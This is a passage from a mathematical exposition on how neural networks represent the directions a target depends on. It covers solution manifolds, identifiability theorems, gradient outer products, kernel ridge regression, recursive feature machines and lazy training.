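agree for every x. Each neuron of the second is a neuron of the first with its inner weights and bias reversed in sign. This reversal leaves WᵀW unchanged. Yet at the origin all three hidden neurons of the first network output 0, while those of the second output 2, 1 and 1. So even the function and the Gram matrix together do not determine the geometry of the hidden representation.

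### All the solutions of a linear network

These examples show that other solutions exist. Braun and colleagues determined how many there are, and what sets the good ones apart, for two-layer linear networks, which compute W₂W₁x without a nonlinearity or biases. They call the set of all weight pairs that minimize training error the solution manifold. Given one solution, we can get others by choosing an invertible matrix Q and replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The output stays the same because Q⁻¹Q cancels, but the hidden representation of every input is multiplied by Q.

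Inputs that vary in irrelevant directions add more freedom, because the first layer may pass those directions on to the hidden layer as long as the second layer can cancel them. Braun and colleagues simulated a random walk on the manifold, during which the weights and hidden representations kept changing while the output stayed constant. A linear decoder they fitted to the hidden layer at the start of the walk soon failed.

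They then divided the manifold into four classes. In the table, the columns of X are the training inputs, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

| Class of solution | What it minimizes besides the training error | Similarities between hidden representations |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | nothing | almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | the overall map, ‖W₂W₁‖² | almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | unique, given the data |
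| Minimum weight norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | unique, given the data |

Braun and colleagues call the almost arbitrary representations task-agnostic and the unique ones task-specific. In one example, a network had to learn where items belong in a hierarchy, and a random input vector represented each item. They found a general linear solution whose hidden representations, plotted as points, formed the outline of an elephant. In the minimum-representation-norm solution, items that were close in the hierarchy had similar representations. In the minimum-weight-norm solution, the similarities also reflected the statistics of the input vectors.

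A target with one output shows why a small weight norm has this effect. Let the target be x₁ and let the network compute a·(W₁x), where the vector a is the readout. Rotate the hidden space so that a lies along its first axis. To match the target, the first row of W₁ must then be (1/‖a‖, 0, …, 0), while the remaining rows are free because they have no effect on the output. The total squared weight is

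‖a‖² + 1/‖a‖² + (the squared weights in the remaining rows),

which is smallest when ‖a‖ = 1 and the remaining rows are zero. The hidden similarity of x and x′ is then x₁x₁′, so the irrelevant coordinates have gone. Undoing the rotation spreads x₁ over several neurons without changing any similarity.

Robustness to parameter noise favors task-specific representations for a related reason. Random noise in W₂ multiplies the hidden activities W₁x, and noise in W₁ passes through W₂. With suitably scaled noise, the expected increase in error is proportional to ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², plus a constant, so it is smallest for the minimum-representation-norm solutions. Noise in the inputs passes through the product W₂W₁, so robustness to it favors a small overall map but does not distinguish between solutions with the same product, however different their hidden layers are. The error on new data also depends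 only on the product, so a low test error gives no information about whether the hidden representation is task-specific.

No comparable description exists for nonlinear networks, so Braun and colleagues tested the same ideas numerically on ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons trained on handwritten digits. They rearranged one trained network's hidden activities for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted label in the training set. The scores behind the labels could still change, so the network's output may not have stayed the same.

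They also changed networks from eight random starts in ways that preserve the function exactly, at least on the training inputs. They rescaled neurons, duplicated them with halved readout weights, added neurons with zero readout weight, and altered the inner weights along directions in which the training images never vary. With almost no noise, none of these changes raised the test error. Parameter noise hurt networks with rescaled, duplicated or added neurons more than it hurt the originals, though duplication did less harm because the duplicates' noise partly averaged out. Input noise hurt only the networks whose inner weights had been altered along the unused input directions.

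A penalty on squared weights, which weight decay applies during training, would also rule out the earlier examples, though an exact fit alone allows them. The three-neuron network for x₁² has a total squared weight of 6.5, while a single neuron with inner weights (1, 0) and readout weight 1 computes the same function with a total of 2. The six canceling neurons add 12 to the total when their vectors have unit length, and deleting them doesn't change the function.

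### What counts as the same function

Braun and colleagues conclude that networks can have the same function with different representations, and different functions with similar representations. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that similar representations imply similar functions. Both results are correct, and they don't contradict each other because they use different definitions.

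Let Z₁ and Z₂ be two hidden representations of the input X, and let Y be the quantity to predict. Write I(A; B | C) for the information that A provides about B when C is already known. Almudévar and Ortega define Z₁ and Z₂ as functionally similar for the task Y if

I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0,

so that neither adds anything about Y to the other. They are representationally similar if the same equations hold with X in place of Y. When Y is a function of X, two representations with the same information about X must also have the same information about Y, and the implication follows.

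Braun and colleagues use "function" to mean what the whole network computes, including its readout. Suppose two networks share a frozen random layer, but one has a readout for x₁² and the other has a readout for x₂². Their representations are identical but their functions differ, so representation and function are dissociated in this sense. Under the information definition, the two layers are functionally similar for both tasks, because a suitable readout could extract either target from either layer.

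The definitions of representational similarity also differ. Braun and colleagues compare inner products, which change when an invertible matrix Q stretches the hidden space. Stretching loses no information, so it doesn't affect the information definition. Almudévar and Ortega also give a version that allows only a chosen family of maps between representations. They find the map in the family that best predicts each representation from the other, measure the share of variance it explains, and keep the lower of the two scores. Adding maps to the family never lowers the score. A stretched representation counts as different from the original if the family contains only rotations and reflections, but as the same if it contains all affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift).

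The two accounts agree that networks can perform the same task without having similar representations, and this converse is what matters for recovering directions. For example, we can compute x₁² from the hidden activities of the three-neuron network, but we cannot compute x₂² from x₁² alone.

Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained image classifiers. They tested functional similarity by stitching, in which a simple trained map feeds one network's hidden representation into the later layers of another. As representational similarity approached its maximum, the chance that the stitched network kept at least about 95 percent of the second network's accuracy approached one. Many pairs with low representational similarity also kept that much accuracy. The study covered only fully connected and convolutional networks, and did not compare one kind with the other.

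Stitching can also make networks look more alike than they are. If x₁ and x₂ were equal in every example, a network that used only x₁ would stitch perfectly to one that used only x₂. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg studied this problem in image classifiers that rely on different visual cues (*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, 2026). They replaced each training image with an artificial one, optimized from random noise until the first network represented it almost exactly like the original. When they trained the connecting map on these images, stitching exposed differences that the standard test had missed. The same method would distinguish the x₁ network from the x₂ network, because the artificial inputs would match the originals in x₁ but not in x₂.

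### Two networks that draw the same skull

Braun and colleagues built many of their unusual representations on purpose. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that reached the same output in different ways. Each network takes a pixel's two coordinates and its distance from the center, and returns the pixel's color. Running it over all pixels produces an image, in this case a skull. Because the networks have so few inputs, the researchers could plot every hidden neuron's output as an image too.

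The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor chose parents from 15 images, and an evolutionary algorithm varied the weights and wiring of their underlying networks to produce the next generation. Nobody had set the skull as a goal. Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved network into an ordinary layered one that computes the same function. They made the second network by giving the same architecture new random weights and training it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, and the two images look identical.

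The hidden neurons look very different. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show an irregular patchwork, and the two sides of the skull match only in the output layer. As with x₂ in the three-neuron network, the output has a regularity that the hidden layer lacks. The researchers call a disorderly representation like the trained network's a fractured entangled representation.

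They also varied single weights to see how the picture changed. In the evolved network, some weights controlled recognizable features, such as the height of the mouth, and most changes still left a plausible skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the image and usually broke its symmetry.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network has an orderly representation that is merely rotated, and so not visible in any single neuron. They plotted the principal components of each layer, which do not depend on how the neurons divide the hidden space, and moved the weights in random directions instead of one at a time. The trained network still looked disorderly, and the evolved network still produced meaningful variations. They found the same contrast with two other Picbreeder images and with trained ReLU networks.

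The comparison does not isolate a cause, because evolution and gradient descent differed in their starting points, in how the architecture arose, and in whether there was a fixed target. The results on parameter noise suggest one possible explanation. Evolution altered the weights in every generation, and visitors kept the pictures that still looked interesting, which may have favored networks that tolerate changes to their weights. Braun and colleagues proved only for linear networks that such tolerance forces a task-specific representation, so this explanation remains a conjecture. Kumar and colleagues expect similar disorder from other methods that optimize for a single fixed goal, not just from gradient descent. They extend the hypothesis to large language models mainly by analogy.

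*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the hypothesis in causal terms: two representations can be equivalent on observed data and still differ under intervention. The skull networks fit this description, since their outputs match at every pixel and differ only when someone changes a weight.

### When the function does determine the weights

Several theorems from the 1990s prove that, under certain conditions, a network's function determines its weights up to a few simple changes, which seems to contradict all these examples. Reordering the neurons always preserves the function. For the activation tanh, which satisfies tanh(−t) = −tanh(t), so does reversing the signs of a neuron's inner weights, bias and readout weight together. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) reviews the conditions under which no other changes preserve the function.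 Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that this is true of tanh networks that are minimal, meaning that no smaller network computes the same function.

Fefferman and Markel extended the result to deeper networks in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* (1993). They required that all weights be nonzero, that the biases in a layer be nonzero and differ in absolute value, and that certain ratios of weights not equal fractions with small denominators. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution meet these conditions with probability one. The proof extends the output to complex inputs and recovers the depth, layer widths and weights from the pattern of points where the output becomes infinite.

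In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, an exact fit can force the neurons to use the right directions. Each neuron has a crease, the hyperplane w_j·x + b_j = 0 on which its slope jumps. Suppose that every readout weight is nonzero and no two neurons share a crease. The network's function then has a crease on each of these hyperplanes. If the function does not change along a direction v, shifting the input space along v must leave the set of creases in place. With finitely many hyperplanes, this is possible only if each is parallel to v, so every w_j is perpendicular to v. All the inner weights therefore lie in the central subspace. The argument does not apply to the six canceling neurons because v_i and −v_i share a crease, where their jumps cancel.

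The premise of such results fails when a network has excess width. If a small network can compute the target exactly, a wider network that also does so has more neurons than it needs. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, call two neurons clones if they have the same inner weights and bias. The output depends on the clones' readout weights only through their sum, so no activation function allows unique recovery of a network with clones.

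Forbidding clones does not always make the representation unique. Let ρ(t) be ReLU capped at 1. Then ρ(t) − ½ρ(2t) − ½ρ(2t − 1) is zero for every t, although no two of the three neurons are clones. Vlačić and Bölcskei constructed other activations for which forbidding clones does guarantee uniqueness.

*Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) shows how one spare neuron changes the set of perfect fits when the activation is smooth. Suppose a minimal network with four hidden neurons fits perfectly and is unique up to reordering. Its 4! = 24 orderings are isolated points in weight space. Now add a fifth neuron with zero readout weight. Its inner weights don't affect the output, so we can change them continuously until they match an existing neuron's. We can then gradually shift the existing neuron's readout weight to the new one,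 still without changing the output. Once the old neuron's readout weight is zero, we can change its inner weights freely too. Repeating these moves connects all the orderings through a continuous set of perfect fits.

The spare neurons also made perfect fits easier to find. In experiments by Şimşek and colleagues, students of width 45 consistently learned a four-neuron teacher's function from 50 random starts, while students of width 5 did so from only some.

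The function a deep ReLU network computes may not determine its weights up to reordering and positive rescaling, even when no neuron can be removed. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved that every architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two has an open set of weights that the function does determine up to these changes. They also constructed an open set of weights for which no neuron can be removed, but a continuous family of weights that differ by more than these changes gives the same function.

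The theorems compare networks whose functions are exactly equal, so they don't apply to wide networks that fit the target only approximately. Such a network's function may well determine its own weights, since Ramakrishnan proved that in one-hidden-layer ReLU networks the weights with only the standard symmetries are dense, meaning that some lie arbitrarily close to any given weights. But two frozen random layers, each with a trained readout, can both come within ε of x₁² while having entirely different inner weights. The crease argument also fails for approximate fits. No finite ReLU network equals x₁² exactly, because x₁² is curved and the network's function is made of flat pieces. An approximating network can therefore have many slight creases that cut across the irrelevant directions and still have only a small error.

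## What a close fit does determine: the gradients of the fitted function

Two networks with nearly the same output can have very different hidden layers. One might still hope to find the relevant directions in the output itself, because functions that are nearly equal would seem to vary in nearly the same directions. A small ripple is enough to break this. The function

f(x) = x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₂)

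stays within 0.01 of the target x₁ everywhere, and its mean squared error is only 0.00005. Its slope along the first axis is always 1. Its slope along the second axis is 10 cos(1000x₂), and the square of that averages 50 under standard Gaussian inputs. The AGOP therefore has a 1 and a 50 as its first two diagonal entries and, to any practical precision, zeros everywhere else. Its top eigenvector lies along the second axis, which has no effect on the target.

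A tighter tolerance does not help. A ripple α sin(ωx₂) changes the function by at most α, but its mean squared slope is about α²ω²/2, which exceeds 1 once ω is larger than about 1.42/α. So for every tolerance, some function within it has a top eigenvector perpendicular to the relevant direction.

A network of neurons that jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold fails in the opposite way. It is constant between the jumps, so its gradient is zero wherever the gradient exists, and its AGOP is the zero matrix however closely the network fits the target.

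Under Gaussian inputs, the Hermite expansion makes the relation between the two kinds of error exact. It splits a smooth function into uncorrelated parts of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on. If v_k is the mean square of the degree-k part of the error f − f*, then

mean squared error = Σ_k v_k and mean squared gradient error = Σ_k k v_k.

The ripple consists of parts whose degree averages about a million, so an error of 0.00005 becomes a gradient error of 50. If the error has no part above degree K, the mean squared gradient error is at most K times the mean squared error. A network with the activation t² computes a polynomial of degree at most two, so when the target is also such a polynomial, a close fit guarantees that the gradients are nearly right. Networks with tanh or ReLU neurons have no such limit on the degree, so a small test error does not rule out a ripple.

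### From gradients to angles

Suppose now that the gradients are close as well. Let ε be the root-mean-square gradient error, so that ε² = E‖∇f − ∇f*‖², and let G be the root-mean-square length of the target's gradient. Write M for the AGOP of f, M* for the AGOP of f*, and e for the difference ∇f − ∇f*. For any unit vector v,

vᵀMv − vᵀM*v = E[2(v·∇f*)(v·e) + (v·e)²].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the first term is at most 2Gε in absolute value, and the second is at most ε². The operator norm of a symmetric matrix A is the largest absolute value of vᵀAv over all unit vectors, so

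‖M − M*‖ ≤ ε(2G + ε).

The AGOPs are therefore close, but we want their leading eigenvectors to be close. Chandler Davis and William Kahan proved the standard theorem on this in 1970. Their bound involves the eigenvalues of both matrices. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, derived a version that needs only a gap between the eigenvalues of the true matrix. *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) states it for the largest principal angle θ, whose sine is at most twice the operator norm of the difference divided by the gap. The target's AGOP has r positive eigenvalues, and all the others are zero, so the gap is simply its smallest positive eigenvalue λ_r. Hence

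sin θ ≤ 2ε(2G + ε) / λ_r.

For a single relevant direction the proof takes a few lines. Let v̂ be the top eigenvector of M, with eigenvalue λ̂, and let u be the unit vector along the irrelevant part of v̂, so that u·v̂ = sin θ. Since the target does not vary along u, M*u = 0. Therefore

λ̂ sin θ = uᵀMv̂ = uᵀ(M − M*)v̂ ≤ ‖M − M*‖.

The top eigenvalue λ̂ is at least λ₁ − ‖M − M*‖. If ‖M − M*‖ is at most λ₁/2, then λ̂ is at least λ₁/2 and the bound follows. If ‖M − M*‖ is larger than λ₁/2, the bound exceeds 1 and holds for any angle.

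For the target x₁, both G and λ₁ equal 1, so a gradient error of 0.01 guarantees an angle of at most 2.3 degrees. The function x₁ + 0.01x₂ has exactly this gradient error and an angle of 0.6 degrees, so the bound is about four times the actual angle here. The bound cannot be improved in general, because Yu and colleagues constructed matrices that differ by barely more than half the gap and whose leading eigenvectors span perpendicular subspaces.

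Estimating a weak direction requires much more accurate gradients. In x₁² + 0.1x₂², the second term contributes 1 percent of the variance. The AGOP's nonzero eigenvalues are 4 and 0.04, and the gradient has a root-mean-square length of about 2. The bound on the angle drops below 90 degrees only when the gradient error is less than 0.005, or a quarter of a percent of the gradient's length. A network could therefore fit x₁² very well and still give no reliable estimate of the second direction.

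### Networks with accurate gradients

In 1991, Hornik proved that networks with suitably accurate gradients exist. If the activation is not constant and its derivatives up to order m are continuous and bounded, networks can approximate any function and its derivatives up to order m arbitrarily well, on average over the inputs, provided the relevant powers of the function and those derivatives have finite averages. The logistic function satisfies the condition on the activation for every m. The theorem requires less of the activation than an earlier one by Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, and it also covers unbounded inputs, including Gaussian ones. With m = 1 and mean squared error, ε can be made arbitrarily small, so for every target with a finite G and any desired accuracy, there is a network whose AGOP recovers the central subspace to that accuracy. The theorem also applies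 to x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₂), so some networks reproduce the ripple and its slopes.

This theorem doesn't cover ReLU, because ReLU's slope jumps at zero. *Error bounds in Sobolev norms for approximations* (2026) proves error bounds for ReLU networks that cover first derivatives as well as values. For the product xy on the unit square, it constructs a network whose values and slopes are within 6/k of those of xy, and whose width grows in proportion to k.

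A network can approximate a target's gradients accurately even if its inner weights were chosen without knowledge of the target. *Fully Deterministic Shallow Neural Networks with Localized Activations* (2026) constructs a space of networks in advance, so that only the coefficients depend on the target. For targets with s square-integrable derivatives, the gradient error in this space shrinks at least as fast as N^(−(s−1)/d), where N measures the size of the space and d is the number of inputs. No linear space of the same dimension fixed in advance has a better worst-case rate. At this rate, with ten inputs and s = 3, halving the gradient error takes about 32 times as many terms. With 1000 inputs it takes about 2⁵⁰⁰ times as many, so the method is practical only in low dimensions.

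An exact fit has exactly the right gradients, but its neurons can still point the wrong way, as in the three-neuron network for x₁². This can happen even with a linear target. Take unit vectors u₁ and u₂ at 80 degrees on either side of the first axis, and let

f(x) = p[ReLU(u₁·x) − ReLU(−u₁·x) + ReLU(u₂·x) − ReLU(−u₂·x)].

Each pair of neurons sums to a linear function, so f(x) = p(u₁ + u₂)·x, which equals x₁ when p is about 2.88. The AGOP's only nonzero entry is for the first coordinate, although all four neurons lie 80 degrees from that axis. Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues proved in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) that four or more ReLU neurons without biases can represent a linear target exactly while their largest misalignment is any chosen angle between 0 and 90 degrees. With only two neurons, an exact fit forces both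 onto the target's axis. The AGOP is the same in all these cases, so it cannot show how well the neurons align with the target.

### Learning the gradients from data

So far the target has been known. In *On learning the derivatives of an unknown mapping with multilayer feedforward networks* (1992), A. Ronald Gallant and Halbert White studied networks that have to learn the target from examples. They proved that least-squares estimates of both its values and its derivatives are strongly consistent, meaning that the error tends to zero with probability one, provided that the number of hidden neurons and the number of examples increase together. By the bound above, the angle between the estimated and true subspaces then tends to zero too. They applied this to chaotic dynamics, where the task is to recover a nonlinear map from a series of its successive values.

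The condition on growth matters because a network that is large for its data could fit every example but oscillate between them. Gallant and White's theorem applies to networks that minimize the squared error, which gradient descent may not do. Consistency is also a property of the limit as the number of examples grows, so it doesn't establish how many examples are enough for a particular problem.

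A training objective that penalizes large gradients of the fitted function also discourages ripples directly. *Sobolev Regularized Score Difference Estimation in Diffusion Models* (2026) proves a convergence rate in the number of samples for neural network estimators trained with such a penalty.

### Finding the directions before the function

All these results recover the directions from an accurate approximation of the target. Zhu and colleagues proved that the directions can be recovered from a predictor even while its predictions are still poor. They used kernel ridge regression, whose features never change.

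A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. Zhu and colleagues use kernels of the form g(x·x′/d), such as the exponential of x·x′/d. The fitted predictor is a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to the n training inputs,

f̂(x) = Σ_i α_i g(x·x_i/d).

If K is the n-by-n matrix of similarities between training inputs and y is the list of training labels, the coefficients α solve (K + λI)α = y. The constant λ, called the ridge parameter, keeps the coefficients from growing too large. The labels influence only the coefficients. The kernel gives the same similarity when both inputs are rotated together, so it favors no direction.

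The gradient of the predictor can favor some directions all the same. It is

∇f̂(x) = (1/d) Σ_i α_i g′(x·x_i/d) x_i,

a weighted sum of training inputs, like the change that a gradient step makes to an inner weight. Since the α_i depend on the labels, the sum can lean toward the relevant directions. Zhu and colleagues compute the AGOP from these gradients at the training inputs.

Their theorem assumes inputs whose d coordinates are independent and equally likely to be −1 or 1. The target is a polynomial h(Ux), and both its degree and r stay fixed as d grows. The labels may contain Gaussian noise. The number of examples is n = d^(p+δ), where p is a whole number and δ is strictly between 0 and 1.

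On these inputs there are about d^k/k! products of k coordinates, so d^(p+δ) examples are many more than the products of degree up to p, but far fewer than those of degree p + 1. Earlier work by Song Mei, Theodor Misiakiewicz and Andrea Montanari showed that with this many examples, kernel ridge regression learns the part of the target of degree at most p and misses nearly all the rest. Its mean squared error therefore tends to the variance of the parts above degree p.

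Zhu and colleagues proved that the AGOP of the fitted predictor approaches the AGOP of the part of the target it has learned. If that part varies along every relevant direction, then by the Davis–Kahan theorem the largest principal angle between the span of the predictor's top AGOP eigenvectors and the central subspace tends to zero. The number of examples needed to find the directions therefore depends on the lowest degree at which the learned part varies along all of them, while the number needed to predict accurately with this kernel depends on the target's highest degree.

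The result requires the smallest eigenvalue of the AGOP of h, after removing the parts of h above degree p, to stay above a positive constant κ. It also requires the kernel function g to be analytic near zero, have no negative derivatives there, and be regular near one. Exponential kernels meet these conditions on g, as do Gaussian kernels on inputs of fixed length.

The central subspace must also not lie too close to a few coordinate axes. Zhu and colleagues measure this by the coherence, which is d/r times the largest squared length of a unit coordinate vector's projection onto the subspace. The coherence is 1 when these projections all have the same length and d/r when the subspace contains a coordinate axis. The theorem allows it to grow a little more slowly than d^(1/2+δ/4), which excludes targets that depend on only one coordinate. Some such condition is unavoidable on these inputs.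 For example, the target x₁² equals 1 at every input, so the data contain no information about its direction.

### Half the variance, the whole direction

Zhu and colleagues tested the prediction with d = 100. One of their targets depends on a single projection z = u·x, where u is a random unit vector:

h(z) = He₁(z) + He₄(z)/√24.

Here He₁(z) = z and He₄(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3 are Hermite polynomials. When z is standard normal, He₄(z) has variance 24, so the two terms each have variance 1. With a random u, the projection of the binary inputs is close to normal, so these variances hold approximately.

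When p = 1 and δ = ½, in the limit of large d, the predictor learns z but misses the degree-four term, so about half the variance stays unexplained. But the gradient of z is u at every input, so the AGOP of the learned part is uuᵀ. Its only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is u, the relevant direction.

The number of examples scales as d^1.5 for finding the direction and as d⁴ for predicting accurately with the fixed kernel. At d = 100 these expressions equal 1,000 and 100 million, but the theory leaves out constant factors, so they show how the requirements grow with dimension, not how many examples are needed at d = 100. For instance, 100 binary coordinates have only about 3.9 million different products of four, about 25 times fewer than 100⁴. The error terms for the AGOP include d^(−δ/2) and d^(−(1−δ)/2). For δ = ½ both are about 0.32 at d = 100, before any constants, so at this size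 the theorem alone guarantees little and more of the evidence comes from the experiments.

In the experiments, the labels had noise of variance 0.01, and Zhu and colleagues averaged the results over ten runs. As they used more examples, the angle between the top eigenvector and u eventually became small while the test error was still relatively large, as the theory predicts.

A simpler method would also work for this target, because it has a linear part. The average of y times x over the examples already converges to u. The second target is harder:

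h(z₁, z₂) = z₁z₂ + ½(z₁² − 1)(z₂² − 1).

Both terms again have variance 1. For normal z₁ and z₂, the average of y times x is zero, so linear regression finds neither direction. The product z₁z₂ varies along both relevant directions, so p = 2 is enough to find the plane, and the number of examples needed scales as d^(2+δ) instead of d⁴. In the experiments, the angle also became small while the test error remained large.

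The pattern also appeared with Gaussian inputs, with a different kernel, and with sparse relevant directions of about four coordinates each. The theorem doesn't cover Gaussian inputs or sparse directions, so its conditions are probably stricter than necessary.

The gradients of a fitted function can reveal the directions on which a target depends even when training does not change the features. This can happen in kernel ridge regression, which has no hidden neurons to train and uses the same features for every target.

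### Feeding the directions back

The first predictor makes no use of the directions its gradients reveal. One remedy is to project the inputs onto the estimated subspace and fit a new function of only r variables. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had earlier proposed a more gradual method, the recursive feature machine, which changes the kernel's notion of similarity. They used the kernel

K_M(x, x′) = exp(−γ √((x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′))),

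where γ is a positive constant and the matrix M determines how much a difference in each direction counts. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Set M to the identity matrix, so that all directions count equally.
2. Fit a predictor by kernel regression with K_M.
3. Compute the AGOP of this predictor over the training inputs and make it the new M.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a chosen number of rounds.

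If M had a 1 in its first diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere, two inputs with the same first coordinate would be at distance zero, and the predictor would give them the same output. In practice the AGOP shrinks most directions without removing them. Using K_M is the same as multiplying every input by the square root of M and then applying the original kernel, so each round stretches the input space along the directions in which the last predictor varied most. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), which uses the method to find directions for concepts inside language models, compares this to a "supervised" form of principal component analysis. The AGOP finds the directions in which the prediction varies most, while ordinary principal component analysis finds the directions in which the inputs vary most.

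Radhakrishnan and colleagues demonstrated the effect on photographs of airplanes and trucks with a small star in one corner, white for one class and black for the other. The training set had 500 airplanes and only 53 trucks. The first kernel predictor classified only 55.8 percent of a balanced test set correctly. After further rounds, M gave most weight to the pixels of the star, and test accuracy rose to 100 percent. Training accuracy was 100 percent throughout, so it could not be used to detect the change. The algorithm found the star because its color predicts the labels, whether or not anyone would want a classifier to rely on this artificial shortcut.

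On 121 tabular classification tasks, recursive feature machines reached an average accuracy of 85.4 percent, compared with 83.8 percent for the same kind of kernel without the AGOP step. The AGOP step helped mainly on the larger datasets.

Repeating the cycle could in principle make matters worse, since a poor first predictor might stretch the wrong directions and carry the error into the next fit. Zhu and colleagues ruled this out for the first update under the conditions of their theorem. Their version adds a small multiple η of the identity to the AGOP, so that no direction disappears, and then rescales the matrix. The update stretches every relevant direction by a factor of at least about √(1 + κ/η) relative to the irrelevant ones. With κ = 1 and η = 0.01, this factor is about 10. In their experiments, both the angle and the test error fell substantially over the next rounds, but how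 much the second fit should improve is still a conjecture.

An earlier paper by the same group, *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (2025), tried a variant that draws fresh examples in every round. On a target with four relevant directions in an unknown basis, the AGOP gradually approached the true AGOP. This took more examples and rounds than when the target depended on a few of the original coordinates.

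*Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (Cheng, Kiani and colleagues, 2026) analyzes every round of training for linear predictors. The targets are y = Ex plus noise, where E is a low-rank matrix and the inputs have uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance. With unlimited data, the first ridge regression returns E/(1 + λ), which is E shrunk by a constant factor. Its AGOP is EᵀE/(1 + λ)², whose eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues span exactly the relevant subspace. Later rounds keep this subspace and change only the weight on each direction within it.

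With n examples, the learned feature matrix differs from this ideal by order √(d/n). Cheng and colleagues proved that the error stays at this order in every round, even though the algorithm reuses the same examples. On any fixed dataset, the rounds converge to the linear map that minimizes the squared error plus a smooth penalty. The penalty favors maps of low rank, which depend on few directions.

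## What width does to the directions during training

Kernel ridge regression keeps its features fixed, whereas gradient descent on a neural network can turn the neurons toward the relevant directions. Whether a wide network benefits from this as much as a narrow one depends on the constant that multiplies the sum over neurons, even though this constant doesn't affect what the network can approximate. With one common choice of constant, the neurons turn less as the width grows. In the infinite-width limit, they keep their random initial directions, and the network still fits its training data.

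### How far each neuron moves

Write the network as

f(x) = s Σ_j a_j σ(w_j·x),

where the output factor s may depend on the width m. The readout weights a_j start at random values of order 1, with random signs. Changing s leaves the set of functions that the network can compute unchanged, because rescaling the readout weights undoes it. However, it changes the gradients. We keep the input dimension and the number of training steps fixed and let m grow.

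The gradient of the error with respect to w_j contains the factors s and a_j, and the rest is of order 1. A step of size η therefore changes w_j by an amount Δw_j of order ηs. This changes the neuron's contribution to the output by about s a_j σ′(w_j·x)(Δw_j·x), which is of order ηs². Because Δw_j already contains a_j, this change contains a_j², which is positive whatever the sign of a_j. The changes from the m neurons therefore add up instead of canceling, and the output changes by order ηs²m.

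Training makes steady progress if each step changes the output by order 1. This requires a step size of order 1/(s²m), and each neuron then moves by order

ηs = 1/(sm).

With s = 1/√m, the initial output is of order 1, because a sum of m terms with random signs is of order √m. The step size is also of order 1, and each neuron moves by order 1/√m, which is about 0.01 for 10,000 neurons. With s = 1/m, the mean-field scaling, the step size has to grow in proportion to m, and each neuron moves by order 1 at every width.

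For example, if a unit vector in 1000 dimensions has an overlap of 0.03 with the relevant direction, moving it by 0.01 along that direction raises the overlap to 0.04, while moving it by 1 raises it to 0.72. If the network's output starts at zero, the first gradient step points the same way under both scalings, so it contains the same information about the target. But under the 1/√m scaling, a wide network's neurons barely move.

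Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, derived the same orders of magnitude. They also tracked how training changes the similarity of two hidden representations, divided by m to keep it finite. Under the 1/√m scaling, this change vanishes as m grows, so the hidden representation keeps the geometry of a random layer. The change in the Gram matrix WᵀW, divided by m, also vanishes.

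### The neural tangent kernel and lazy training

The output can change by order 1 even though no neuron moves far. With 10,000 neurons and the 1/√m scaling, each neuron moves by about 0.01, and the output factor multiplies the effect of that move by another 0.01. The 10,000 effects add up to about 1.

Over such short distances the network is almost linear in its weights. If θ is the list of all weights and θ₀ their initial values, then

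f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇_θ f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

Fitting the right-hand side is linear regression on the entries of ∇_θ f(x; θ₀), which depend on the random initial weights but not on the target. Apart from the factor s, these entries are σ(w_j·x) for the readout weights and a_j σ′(w_j·x) x_k for the inner weights. The model therefore has more features than a random-feature network, but they also stay fixed during training.

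The inner product of these gradients for two inputs,

K(x, x′) = ∇_θ f(x; θ₀)·∇_θ f(x′; θ₀),

is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). They proved that as the layers of a network grow wider, this kernel converges to a fixed function and stays there up to any given training time, as *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the Large Depth Limit* (2019) recounts. A gradient step on the example (x_i, y_i) then changes the prediction at every x by −ηK(x, x_i) times the slope of the loss at x_i. In this limit, training the network is a kernel method.

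Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, 2018) called this behavior lazy training and attributed it to the scale of the model's output instead of its width. They multiplied the output by a constant α and divided the loss by α². If the output starts at zero, then over any fixed training time the weights move a distance of order 1/α and differ from the linearized model's weights by only order 1/α².

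A model with a single weight can therefore train lazily. Suppose its output is α(w² − 1), w starts at 1, and the target is 1. With α = 1, the solution is w = √2 ≈ 1.41, while the linearized model gives 1.5. With α = 100, both give 1.005 to three decimals, because the weight needs to change only slightly to reach the target.

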